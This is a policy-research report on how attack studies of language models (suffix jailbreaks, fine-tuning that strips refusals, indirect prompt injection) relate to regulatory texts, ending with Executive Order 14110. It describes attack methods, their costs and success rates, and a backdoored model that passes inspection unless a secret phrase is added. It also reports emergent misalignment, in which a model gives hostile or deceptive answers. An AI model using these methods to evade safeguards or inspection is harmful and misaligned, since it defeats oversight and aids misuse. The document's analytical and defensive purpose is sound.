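# How attack research on language models has shaped regulatory texts

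## Attack studies, regulatory texts and how to trace one into the other

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It does this using billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the program on very large amounts of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, for instance with a weapon or with breaking into a computer network. Safeguards include refusal training, filters and account bans.

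Attack research studies how those safeguards fail. Researchers try to get help that a model should refuse, and publish how often they succeed. Since 2023 they have succeeded often, by wording requests cleverly and by training models further. Over the same years, legislatures, agencies and AI companies wrote their first rules for general-purpose models. Some of those rules draw on attack studies, with or without acknowledgment, while others merely appeared at about the same time.

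### How developers add safeguards

After its first round of training, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or harmless. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, turns it into an assistant. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate sample answers and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make well-rated answers more likely. If the raters reward refusals of dangerous requests, the model learns to refuse them, which is called refusal training. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the initial training text. In adversarial training, they write their own attacks and train the model to withstand them.

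All of that changes the weights, but other safeguards sit outside the model. A filter checks what the user types and what the model answers, and the company watches for patterns of abuse and closes accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that experts wrote for governments, uses the term "defence-in-depth" for combining several such layers because no single one is reliable.

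### Three ways safeguards fail

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it learned to refuse. The user might rephrase the request, or split it into steps that look innocent one at a time. Refusal training is open to this because it works from examples. Developers need specific failures to train against, and an input unlike any of them may get through, so developers patch, attackers look for something new, and the cycle goes on. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes the success rate of attacks as falling but still relatively high. Training on human feedback makes jailbreaks harder "but by no means impossible", in the words of *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). (Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or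 programs try to make a system fail.)

In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the model more to weaken or remove its safeguards. Further training can undo safeguards that earlier training put into the weights. Benign fine-tuning, done on harmless data and without bad intent, sometimes weakens refusals too. For example, a hospital that adapts a model to its own records may end up with one that is less likely than the original to refuse harmful requests.

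Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, is an attack on AI agents, which read web pages and email, run programs and send messages on a user's behalf. An attacker can hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The model receives the user's orders and the attacker's text as one stream of words, and may follow the attacker's instructions. For example, an agent summarising an inbox might read an email telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Account bans help against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, but do little against hijacking because the user is the victim.

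### What changes when an attacker has the weights

Many commercial models run only on computers that the provider controls, and users exchange text with them over the internet through the provider's filters. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe the consequences of making weights downloadable. They write for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models and so has no obvious motive to exaggerate the dangers.

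Once a model's weights are released, the developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what, and its external filters and account bans no longer apply. Anyone with the equipment can fine-tune the refusals away and pass the altered copy on, so one skilled attacker can supply many unskilled ones. Nobody can recall the release. The developer may publish a corrected version, but users must choose to install it. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and skill to run and fine-tune that the risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

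*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting downloads is misdirected, because companies that sell fine-tuning as a service expose their closed models to the same attack. Researchers have indeed carried out this attack on a closed model through its maker's service. But the conclusion follows only in part, because a company that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect the training data, test the altered model and block the customer, whereas nobody has those controls once a model has been downloaded.

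The harder dispute is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. An attack study can show that a model's refusals can be removed, but it rarely settles how much the resulting answers would help a criminal who also has a search engine.

### Regulatory texts by legal force

In this report, "regulatory text" means any law, order, official guidance, code of practice or developer framework that sets expectations for model providers. Statutes, which legislatures pass, have the most force because courts can enforce them. European Union regulations work the same way for the purposes of this report. In the United States, federal agencies turn broad statutes into detailed rules, which are also binding. An agency generally has to publish a draft, invite public comments and consider them before it issues the final rule.

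An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It affects companies only through powers the government already has. A later president can withdraw an executive order or a presidential memorandum. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Biden administration issued a memorandum in 2021 committing agencies to evidence-based decisions, and that the Trump administration withdrew it four years later and issued its own order on "gold standard" science.

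A standards agency's voluntary guidance describes good practice. Companies face no penalty for ignoring it, although it can become binding later if a contract or statute refers to it. A code of practice is closer to law. The statute sets a general duty, and the code describes one accepted way to meet it. A company that declines to sign the code must show by other means that it complies with the statute.

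The last kind of text is the company framework, in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twelve companies with one by December 2025. The company writes, interprets and can rewrite its own framework, unless a law provides otherwise.

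Few AI policy documents are binding law. Of the 103 documents in the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, six create legal obligations. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) examined 13 documents from the EU, the United Nations and similar bodies, and the EU AI Act was the only regulation among them. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found 558 bills with AI in their titles across the six most recent US Congresses, of which 14 became law. So if attack research has influenced regulatory texts, most of that influence is likely to be in texts that no court enforces directly.

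### How often policy documents cite research

Policy documents seldom cite scientific papers. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang et al., 2024) matched 18.3 million papers from 2010 to 2019 with Overton, a worldwide database of policy documents, and found that only 3.9% were cited in at least one. The share was 0.93% in mathematics and computer science and 12.34% in the social sciences and humanities, according to a summary of the results in *Sci2Pol* (2025). These rates suggest that any single attack paper is unlikely to be cited. However, they cover formally published work, and much AI research reaches its readers as preprints, which authors post before peer review.

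The closest published count for AI policy comes from Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*. They collected nearly 10,000 policy documents on AI and over 1.6 million links from these to research articles. They classed a link as direct if the policy document cites the article, and indirect if it cites another policy document that cites the article. According to their own summary, about 6% of the links were direct and about 94% were indirect, and the intermediate document usually came from an intergovernmental organisation.

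The 94% figure overstates indirect influence, because a guideline that cites one report with 400 references gains up to 400 indirect routes at once, though its drafters may have read none of the 400 papers. Even so, anyone who searches only a regulation's own footnotes will miss studies that reached the drafters through another report. The count covers research cited in AI policy generally, with no separate figure for AI safety or attack research.

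Tran and colleagues looked at an earlier stage, when outsiders submit evidence to US agencies. They gathered 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against hand-labelled comments. For comments of equal length, universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. Preprints accounted for 41.9% of the 4,451 citations to research. In *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) found that papers on AI and policy from the United States, Europe and South Korea also cited preprints more often between 2015 and 2024. They link sharp increases in the United States to the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT. Preprints complicate tracing because authors revise them, and a regulator may have read a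 version with different numbers.

Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the comments changed anything, but they report a study by Alexander Love, who analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments, including ones they reject, to build a record that will stand up in court.

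### Three grades of evidence for influence

Counting citations therefore misses some real influence and includes some that never happened, so it is better to grade the evidence case by case. The examples here are made up.

- *Citation*: the regulatory text cites the study. "Providers should retest refusals after fine-tuning (Ortega and Lund, 2024)."
- *Trace*: the text has no citation, but its wording or its drafters lead back to the research. A bill demands tests with "no more than 37 training examples", a number found in one earlier paper and nowhere else.
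- *Timing*: only the dates fit. A study of jailbreaks comes out in March, and an agency proposes a rule on jailbreaks in June.

A citation is good evidence that someone involved in the drafting knew of the study. It is weaker evidence that the study changed the text, since drafters also add references to support what they had already decided. Guidance documents often have reference lists, but statutes and executive orders seldom do, so the lack of a citation in a statute is very weak evidence that a study had no influence. For a law, any citation is usually in an accompanying report or impact assessment.

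Trace evidence can show influence that footnotes leave out. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) argues from two case studies that research enters AI governance through working relationships, and that "translating" findings for policymakers is not enough. Influence of that sort can be traced through the people involved and the phrases that reappear. The indirect routes that Cao and colleagues counted also belong in this grade if the borrowed passage can be identified. However, a phrase may already have been in common use. If five papers and a company blog used it before the regulatory text did, it can't be traced to any one of them.

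An attack paper published before a rule could have influenced it, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. New attack papers appear so often that almost any rule on the subject will follow one closely. Policy also has many other causes, and *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) lists electoral pressure, stakeholder interests and the media among them.

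### Checking a policy sentence against its study

A regulatory text can cite a study and still misrepresent it. The position paper *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) made a related check on a large scale. It reviewed policy documents from the United States, the EU and China and compared the technical tools those documents assume are available with what research could deliver. Six questions are enough to check one sentence against one study.

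1. **Which models did the researchers attack?** A result on one model need not hold for another. If the policy sentence speaks of "language models" in general, the study should have shown transfer, meaning that an attack developed on one model also worked on others.

2. **What access did they have?** They may have had a chat window, a paid fine-tuning service or the weights themselves. An attack that needs the weights is no evidence about a model that nobody outside the company can download.

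3. **What did the attack cost?** This includes money, computing power, hours and skill. Together with access and motive, cost makes up the threat model: the assumptions about who attacks, with what means and to what end. Almost any safeguard fails against an attacker with unlimited resources, so a bare statement that one "can be bypassed" tells a regulator little.

4. **How did they measure success?** The standard figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which the attacked model complies. It depends on which requests the researchers chose, on who judged the answers (a person, another model, or a crude search for words of refusal) and on how many attempts they allowed. The last point can swamp the others. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time on each try and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about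 92%. Both 5% and 92% are honest descriptions of the same attack on the same model. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success will inflate the figure further, because an answer can be willing and useless.

5. **What did the authors say the result did not show?** Most papers list their limits, such as small samples, old models or no test of real-world harm. These are the first things to vanish when a finding shrinks to half a sentence in a recital.

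6. **Was the result still current when the text appeared?** Developers replace models within months, and official texts are slow. In the figures from Fang and colleagues, policy documents had cited 6.47% of the papers from 2010 but only 0.78% of those from 2019. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints a table of jailbreak methods and notes beside it that many current models resist most of them, although people keep finding new ones. A sentence such as "jailbreaks defeat the leading models" can thus be true of the field while every attack in its footnote has stopped working.

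## What the attack studies of 2023 found and how far the findings still hold

Policy documents on AI repeatedly cite a handful of preprints from July to November 2023. One describes a jailbreak, and the others describe fine-tuning attacks. Newer models have since replaced every model they tested, and several of the headline figures depend on choices that a one-line citation leaves out.

### A jailbreak that carries over to other models

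Until 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the work with a program that searches for a suffix to add to the end of a harmful request. The suffix often reads like gibberish. The program changes it repeatedly, keeping the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A model that begins this way usually goes on to answer the request. The suffix is "universal" because one string works for many different requests.

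The search needs a model's weights, so the team ran it on two sizes of Vicuna, an open-weight model, and for one of the suffixes also on two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight model. When the team tuned a suffix on one model and tried it on 100 new requests to the same model, it succeeded 98% of the time on the smaller Vicuna and 84% of the time on Llama 2. The suffixes transferred surprisingly well to other models. The team sent them, with 388 harmful requests, to five closed models whose weights it had never seen.

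| Closed model | No attack | Best single short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the right-hand column, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes drew a harmful answer. The standard for PaLM 2 was looser still, because the team sampled eight answers each time and needed only one to be harmful. The Claude 2 figure amounts to about 8 of 388 requests.

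The paper gives three different top success rates for GPT-4: "up to 84%" in the introduction (for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together), 53.6% in the overview of results, and 46.9% in the detailed table. Someone citing the paper on GPT-4 could in good faith use any of these, or the 34.5% for a single suffix.

Zou and colleagues qualify their transfer results. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it was partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks tend to transfer well between a model and its copies. A filter in Claude's chat interface may partly explain why the attacks had low success rates against it. The team told the companies before publishing and expected the examples to stop working. In a small side test on GPT-3.5, one author reworded by hand the requests for which the suffixes had failed, with 30 seconds for each, and the model then answered nearly all of them.

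The study is good evidence that attackers can build a working jailbreak for a model without its weights. But one of the five models almost always refused, so the study gives little support to the claim that one suffix defeats the leading models in general.

### Fine-tuning through a provider's own service

In 2023 OpenAI started letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. A customer uploads example conversations, OpenAI trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy without seeing its weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested whether the copy still refuses harmful requests in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They ran the same experiments on the smallest Llama 2 chat model, whose weights Meta had published.

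The test used 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses prohibited by the companies' own policies. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
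| 10 identity-shifting examples (highest rate) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| About 50,000 harmless instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| About 15,000 harmless instructions | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The harmful examples pair dangerous requests with compliant answers. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten of them cost less than $0.20. OpenAI's checks on training data flagged none of the full set of 100 examples, but a better filter could have caught them, since GPT-4 gave all 100 the top harm score when asked to grade them.

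Identity-shifting examples are harder to stop because nothing in them is openly harmful. They use innocuous requests to train the model to adopt a persona that always obeys. None of the filters the team tried, including GPT-4, flagged them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 7.3% after three passes through the ten examples to 87.3% after ten.

Benign fine-tuning did much less damage. To imitate a customer who takes no precautions, the team had deleted examples that looked related to safety, 1,902 from the larger benign dataset and 387 from the smaller one. A customer who used the original data might have seen a smaller effect. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo answers that fully complied with harmful requests fell from 31.8% after one pass of training to 23.0% after five, perhaps because the overtrained model gave poorer answers. Benign fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusals, but it did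 not remove the safeguards entirely, since most answers still fell short of full compliance.

Qi and colleagues also tried some remedies. When they mixed 100 examples of proper refusals into the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above its rate before fine-tuning. They then showed that a harmful model could pass a test done after fine-tuning, which seems an obvious thing for a regulator to require. They trained a copy that complied with only 4.2% of the test requests as written but with 63.3% when a secret phrase was added, so an inspector who did not know the phrase would have passed it.

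*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) describes its measure of harm as "somewhat conceptual". The measure covers whether an answer breaks a usage policy, but not how realistic or serious the resulting harm would be. In January 2024, Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* restated the results for policymakers. Drafters could therefore use the findings without citing the paper itself.

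GPT-4, the stronger model, was also vulnerable to fine-tuning. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, using early access to its fine-tuning interface as part of a red-teaming exercise with OpenAI. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used a weaker model without safeguards to write harmful answers, kept 340 examples and trained GPT-4 on them. The altered model gave harmful answers to 94.9% of the test requests, compared with 6.8% for the original, and did about as well as the original on standard tests of ability.

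Those percentages come from only 59 requests, of which the altered model answered 56 and the original GPT-4 answered 4. With a sample that small, the altered model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 86% to 98%. An answer that gave the help counted as a success even if it also discouraged the user from acting on it. The four requests that the original GPT-4 granted were for an article promoting gambling, tax advice, and emails advertising payday loans and a multi-level marketing scheme. A percentage that includes such requests is weak evidence about weapons. The team separately tried 16 harder requests. The altered model answered 10 at once and the other 6 after further conversation, but nobody tested whether the instructions would work.

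The widely quoted cost of "under $245" is an estimate. It includes $135 for people to write requests and about $63 for fine-tuning. OpenAI was not yet selling fine-tuning for GPT-4, so Zhan and colleagues had to guess its price, and an ordinary customer could not have carried out the attack at the time. OpenAI added filters after the team reported the problem, but the same training examples still passed them when the team wrote the paper.

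A month later, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reported that the filter on GPT-4 fine-tuning now blocked openly harmful data. Benign data passed the filter, and fine-tuning on it raised the average harm score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. This is a far larger increase than Qi and colleagues found with benign data, but the results are hard to compare because the later paper reports a starting score of 4.33 for GPT-3.5, while Qi and colleagues measured between 1.00 and 1.29 on the same scale.

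### Fine-tuning with the weights in hand

Attackers who have downloaded a model can train it further on any data, with no filter. Two overlapping teams measured what it takes to remove the refusals from Llama 2, which Meta had spent months training for safety. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) covered the version with 13 billion parameters, or weights. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) covered all three sizes, up to 70 billion. Both papers put the cost at under $200.

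LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in a model's weight matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix *W* and trains only a small correction, the product of two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so the layer computes *Wx* + *BAx* instead of *Wx*. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million if *B* is 1,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 1,000. Lermen and colleagues could therefore alter the largest model on a single graphics processor.

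They tested the altered 70B model on 783 harmful requests in seven categories. It refused 5, while the original refused 744. The altered model's scores on two tests of general ability rose by a hundredth each. Gade and colleagues got similar refusal rates from the 13B model. They also compared costs, calculating that Meta's initial training of that model would have cost about $553,000 at the same hourly price.

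They also had a person rate how useful the answers were, which most attack studies of the time did not do. The altered model scored between "moderately helpful" and "very helpful". The ratings are better evidence than a count of refusals, although they came from one person, who judged the text and could not check whether it would work in practice. Neither team released its altered weights, training data or exact method, so nobody can repeat the experiments precisely.

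The policy claims in the two papers differ in tone. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues write that Llama 2 is "likely already capable of being misused to cause harm at scale". Lermen and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on *BadLlama*, call the scope of misuse from current models limited and emphasize future ones. They firmly conclude that developers should test for fine-tuning attacks before publishing weights.

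Even researchers sometimes misreport one another's results. The May 2024 version of *BadLlama* credits Qi and colleagues with finding that ten harmful examples made Llama 2 comply with 50% of requests "given 10 generations". Their paper does report the 50%, but that result did not involve ten generations. Qi and colleagues had turned off the randomness in the model's answers, so repeating a request ten times would have produced much the same answer each time. Gade and colleagues posted the first version of *BadLlama* on 31 October 2023 and revised it twice, so anyone tracing a citation to it needs to check which version was cited.

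The price soon fell from $200. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Meta's next model, Llama 3, for under $0.50 in the 8B version and under $2.50 in the 70B version. The changes fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copies of the model.

### One model, five success rates

An attack success rate depends on much more than the model, as the numbers in the appendices to the paper by Qi and colleagues show. Every row below uses the same weights, those of GPT-3.5 Turbo after a single pass through the larger set of harmless instructions. The counts follow from the published percentages.

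| Test requests | Judge | Answers counted as harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330, based on company policies | GPT-4, top score only | 105 | 31.8% |
| The same 330 | Search for refusal phrases | 147 | 44.5% |
| The same 330 | OpenAI's moderation filter | 6 | 1.8% |
| The same 330 | Perspective, a toxicity filter | 1 | 0.3% |
| 520 from AdvBench | Search for refusal phrases | 105 | 20.2% |

Changing only the judge moves the rate from 0.3% to 44.5%, and changing only the requests cuts it by more than half. Many later studies use AdvBench, the test set that Zou and colleagues published with their suffix attack. Gade and colleagues found it repetitive, since 24 of its 520 requests were slight variations on how to build a bomb.

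There is no simple way to convert scores from one measure to another, because the same measure does not always give the higher score. After 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 scored 80.0% on the policy-based requests with GPT-4 as judge and 95.6% on AdvBench with the phrase search.

The phrase search counts any answer without a stock refusal as harmful. In one test, a model was asked for an article linking vaccines to autism and wrote one explaining that the evidence shows no link. The search counted this as a success for the attacker. The search also missed an answer with real advice on smuggling because it contained the word "illegal". The toxicity filters look for abusive or explicit language, so they miss a polite guide to fraud.

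GPT-4 did better, though how much better depends on the task. Four of the authors rated 400 answers for comparison. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.79 when both only had to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, and 0.54 when they had to match scores from 1 to 5. The harmful-or-harmless comparison split answers at a score of 3, while the published rates count only answers that scored 5.

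None of this yet measures whether an answer would help anyone. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a scoring method around that question. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal (*r* = 1 if so, 0 if not) and rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model agrees to a dangerous request and then produces two vague paragraphs, rated 2 for each quality. The score is (2 + 2 − 2) / 8 = 0.25. A study that counts scores above 0.5 as successes would record a failure, where a phrase search would record a success. Souly and colleagues found that common judges overstate jailbreaks considerably, and that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable as well as less guarded. Even a perfect score has a limit, however, since a convincing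 recipe can be wrong.

Fine-tuning attacks cause less of this loss of ability. After training on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a general test fell only from 8.00 to 7.46 out of 10, and the altered Llama 2 and GPT-4 models lost little or nothing. The argument that jailbroken models are too confused to be dangerous is therefore fair for some attacks but weak for fine-tuning.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models. For at least two of the methods, the measured success rate depended heavily on how answers were scored. With a reduced version of the suffix attack, the most famous of the attacks, Vicuna complied with 90% of 50 requests according to a phrase search, 36% according to a trained classifier and 34% according to a model that applied the StrongREJECT criteria.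 For another attack, which translates requests into less common languages, the phrase search gave a rate of 96.0% across the three models and the StrongREJECT criteria gave 2.7%. The team read the final Vicuna answers for that attack and found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English.

A stricter judge is not necessarily more accurate, and Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to show which judge was right. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared judges on two datasets. The judges that did best break the decision into parts, as StrongREJECT does, instead of making a single overall judgment.

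These problems do most harm in policy when rates are compared between models or between years. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for such comparisons. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, with the same idea of success and the same rule for combining attempts, and each must measure its quantity accurately. In Zou and colleagues' table, PaLM 2 gets eight attempts per prompt and GPT-4 gets one, so their rates of 66.0% and 46.9% do not show that PaLM 2 was easier to jailbreak.

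### Why refusals come off so easily

The 2023 papers showed that a little further training can undo much of a model's safety training, but they offered only guesses at the reason. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that has held up well. The researchers compared models before and after safety training, one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and found most of the difference in the first few tokens of the answer. Safety training had mainly taught the models to open with a refusal, and the rest of the answer followed from that opening. Models without safety training also tended to keep refusing if the researchers started the answer with a few words of refusal.

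Both families of attack work because the safeguard sits in the opening of the answer. The suffix search of 2023 targeted that opening, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples changes the opening tokens more than the rest of the answer. This also suggested a repair. The team trained the model on answers that begin with harmful content and then turn into refusals, which made it more resistant to several attacks, though not immune.

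Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models refuse less often after harmless training, though a simple classifier can still detect from their internal activity whether a request is harmful. The model seems to retain this information but act on it less often. If so, a provider might be able to catch harmful requests to a weakened model by monitoring its internal activity, at least while the provider runs the model.

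Other work has found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave hostile or deceptive answers, including statements that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the team changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the data matters as well as its content.

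This model still refused many harmful requests that a jailbroken model would grant. A rule based on a test that counts refusals, as all the 2023 studies did, could therefore miss the problem. The 20% rate needs the same caution as any other, because the researchers chose questions that brought out the behaviour.

### Defences and the attacks on them

Since 2023 researchers have published dozens of defences against jailbreaks, many with reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The original papers had mostly tested each defence against a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to each defence, as a real one would, and got past most of the 12 with success rates above 90%. A low rate in a paper on a new defence is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers also tried hard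 to break the defence. The high rates in the 2025 study may in turn overstate the practical risk, since its attackers had more computing power and patience than most criminals would devote to a chatbot.

Open-weight models need defences that survive further training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated fine-tuning attacks during training so that the safeguards would withstand them. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then showed, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, that small changes to the attacker's training set-up could defeat this defence and a similar one.

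A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, far more than the ten examples used in the 2023 attack that cost $0.20.

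The method has clear limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering also suits only harms that depend on specialised knowledge. Lermen and colleagues had already pointed out that it does not help where the same ability serves good and bad ends. A scam, for example, mostly requires a persuasive email, and an assistant that could not write one would not be useful. Finally, the filtered models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and larger models may infer more of what the filter removed.

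### The findings applied to current models

For open-weight models, the central finding of 2023 still holds. People who have the weights can remove refusals by fine-tuning, and developers now plan for this. Before OpenAI published an open-weight model in 2025, it fine-tuned the model maliciously to see how dangerous the result would be. Developers can still change how much dangerous knowledge a model contains. The fine-tuning costs reported in 2023 apply only to models of the sizes used then, and Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models now take substantial hardware to fine-tune.

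The attack through a provider's fine-tuning service also worked on later models than those in the original papers. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used commercial fine-tuning services to produce versions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models that complied with requests for help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Filters on training data had improved by then, and the attackers had adapted to them, much as Qi and colleagues predicted with their identity-shifting test. Whether a particular service is vulnerable today depends on checks that the provider can change quickly, so a rule should not rest on any single published attack.

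In work from November 2026, benign fine-tuning still weakens refusals. The size of the effect varies so much with the model, the data and the judge that the 2023 percentages can't predict how much a current model will change. The direction of the effect is reliable enough to justify retesting a model after any fine-tuning, as long as a pass is not taken as proof that nobody has deliberately tampered with the model.

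Of the 2023 findings, those on the suffix attack hold up least well. Using suffixes tuned for the purpose on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025, Nguyen and colleagues still got harmful answers to 28% of requests by the StrongREJECT criteria. The method can therefore work on a newer model when the attacker has the weights, but this does not show that the 2023 transfer figures still hold for closed models, which now often sit behind separate filters. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a jailbreak for every system it had tested, though some had taken its experts far longer than before. Since 2023, the cost of attacking a model of a given size with downloadable weights has fallen from hundreds of dollars to a few, while the best-defended closed models have become harder to attack.

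## Executive Order 14110 and the US report on open-weight models

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the suffix attack became public and less than four weeks after the study of fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. The order cites no attack research, so any argument that those papers influenced it has to rely on its wording, its dates and the people behind it. It gave federal agencies many tasks on AI, including a report on open-weight models, which came out in July 2024. Several of the report's more than 280 endnotes cite attack studies.

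### A definition that looks past safeguards

The order's central term is "dual-use foundation model", which it defines as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

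Two phrases broaden that last condition. A model counts if it performs well at such tasks or "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance, even if users receive it with "technical safeguards that attempt to prevent" them from using the dangerous abilities.

A model that knows a great deal about pathogens but refuses to discuss them meets the order's definition, even though an ordinary user would find it harmless. This matters for closed models as well as open ones. Three days after the signing, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, published expert comments that gave GPT-4 as an example of what the order meant. GPT-4 refused most harmful requests, so if refusals could take a model out of the definition, OpenAI could have argued that GPT-4 was exempt.

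The sentence on safeguards does not depend on attack research, because it would also cover a model with unbreakable safeguards. The drafters may have wanted to know where dangerous abilities exist, much as a government keeps a register of explosives that are locked away. By contrast, research can test whether a model is "easily modified". But the order does not say what cost, skill level or kind of access counts as "easily", or what kind of modification it means. Someone might remove a model's refusals and expose an ability it already has, or train it on specialist data and give it a new one. The fine-tuning attacks of 2023 removed refusals, but they could not by themselves bring Llama 2 under the definition, because a model without refusals must still be good at something dangerous.

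### What the dates allow

Gade and colleagues posted *BadLlama* on the evening of 31 October, the day after the signing, so the order could not have drawn on it unless the White House saw an early draft, and nothing suggests that it did. The wording would otherwise make the paper a leading candidate for the order's source, since its subtitle begins "cheaply removing safety fine-tuning" and section 4.6 of the order warns of "the removal of safeguards within the model". The GPT-4 study by Zhan and colleagues followed in November.

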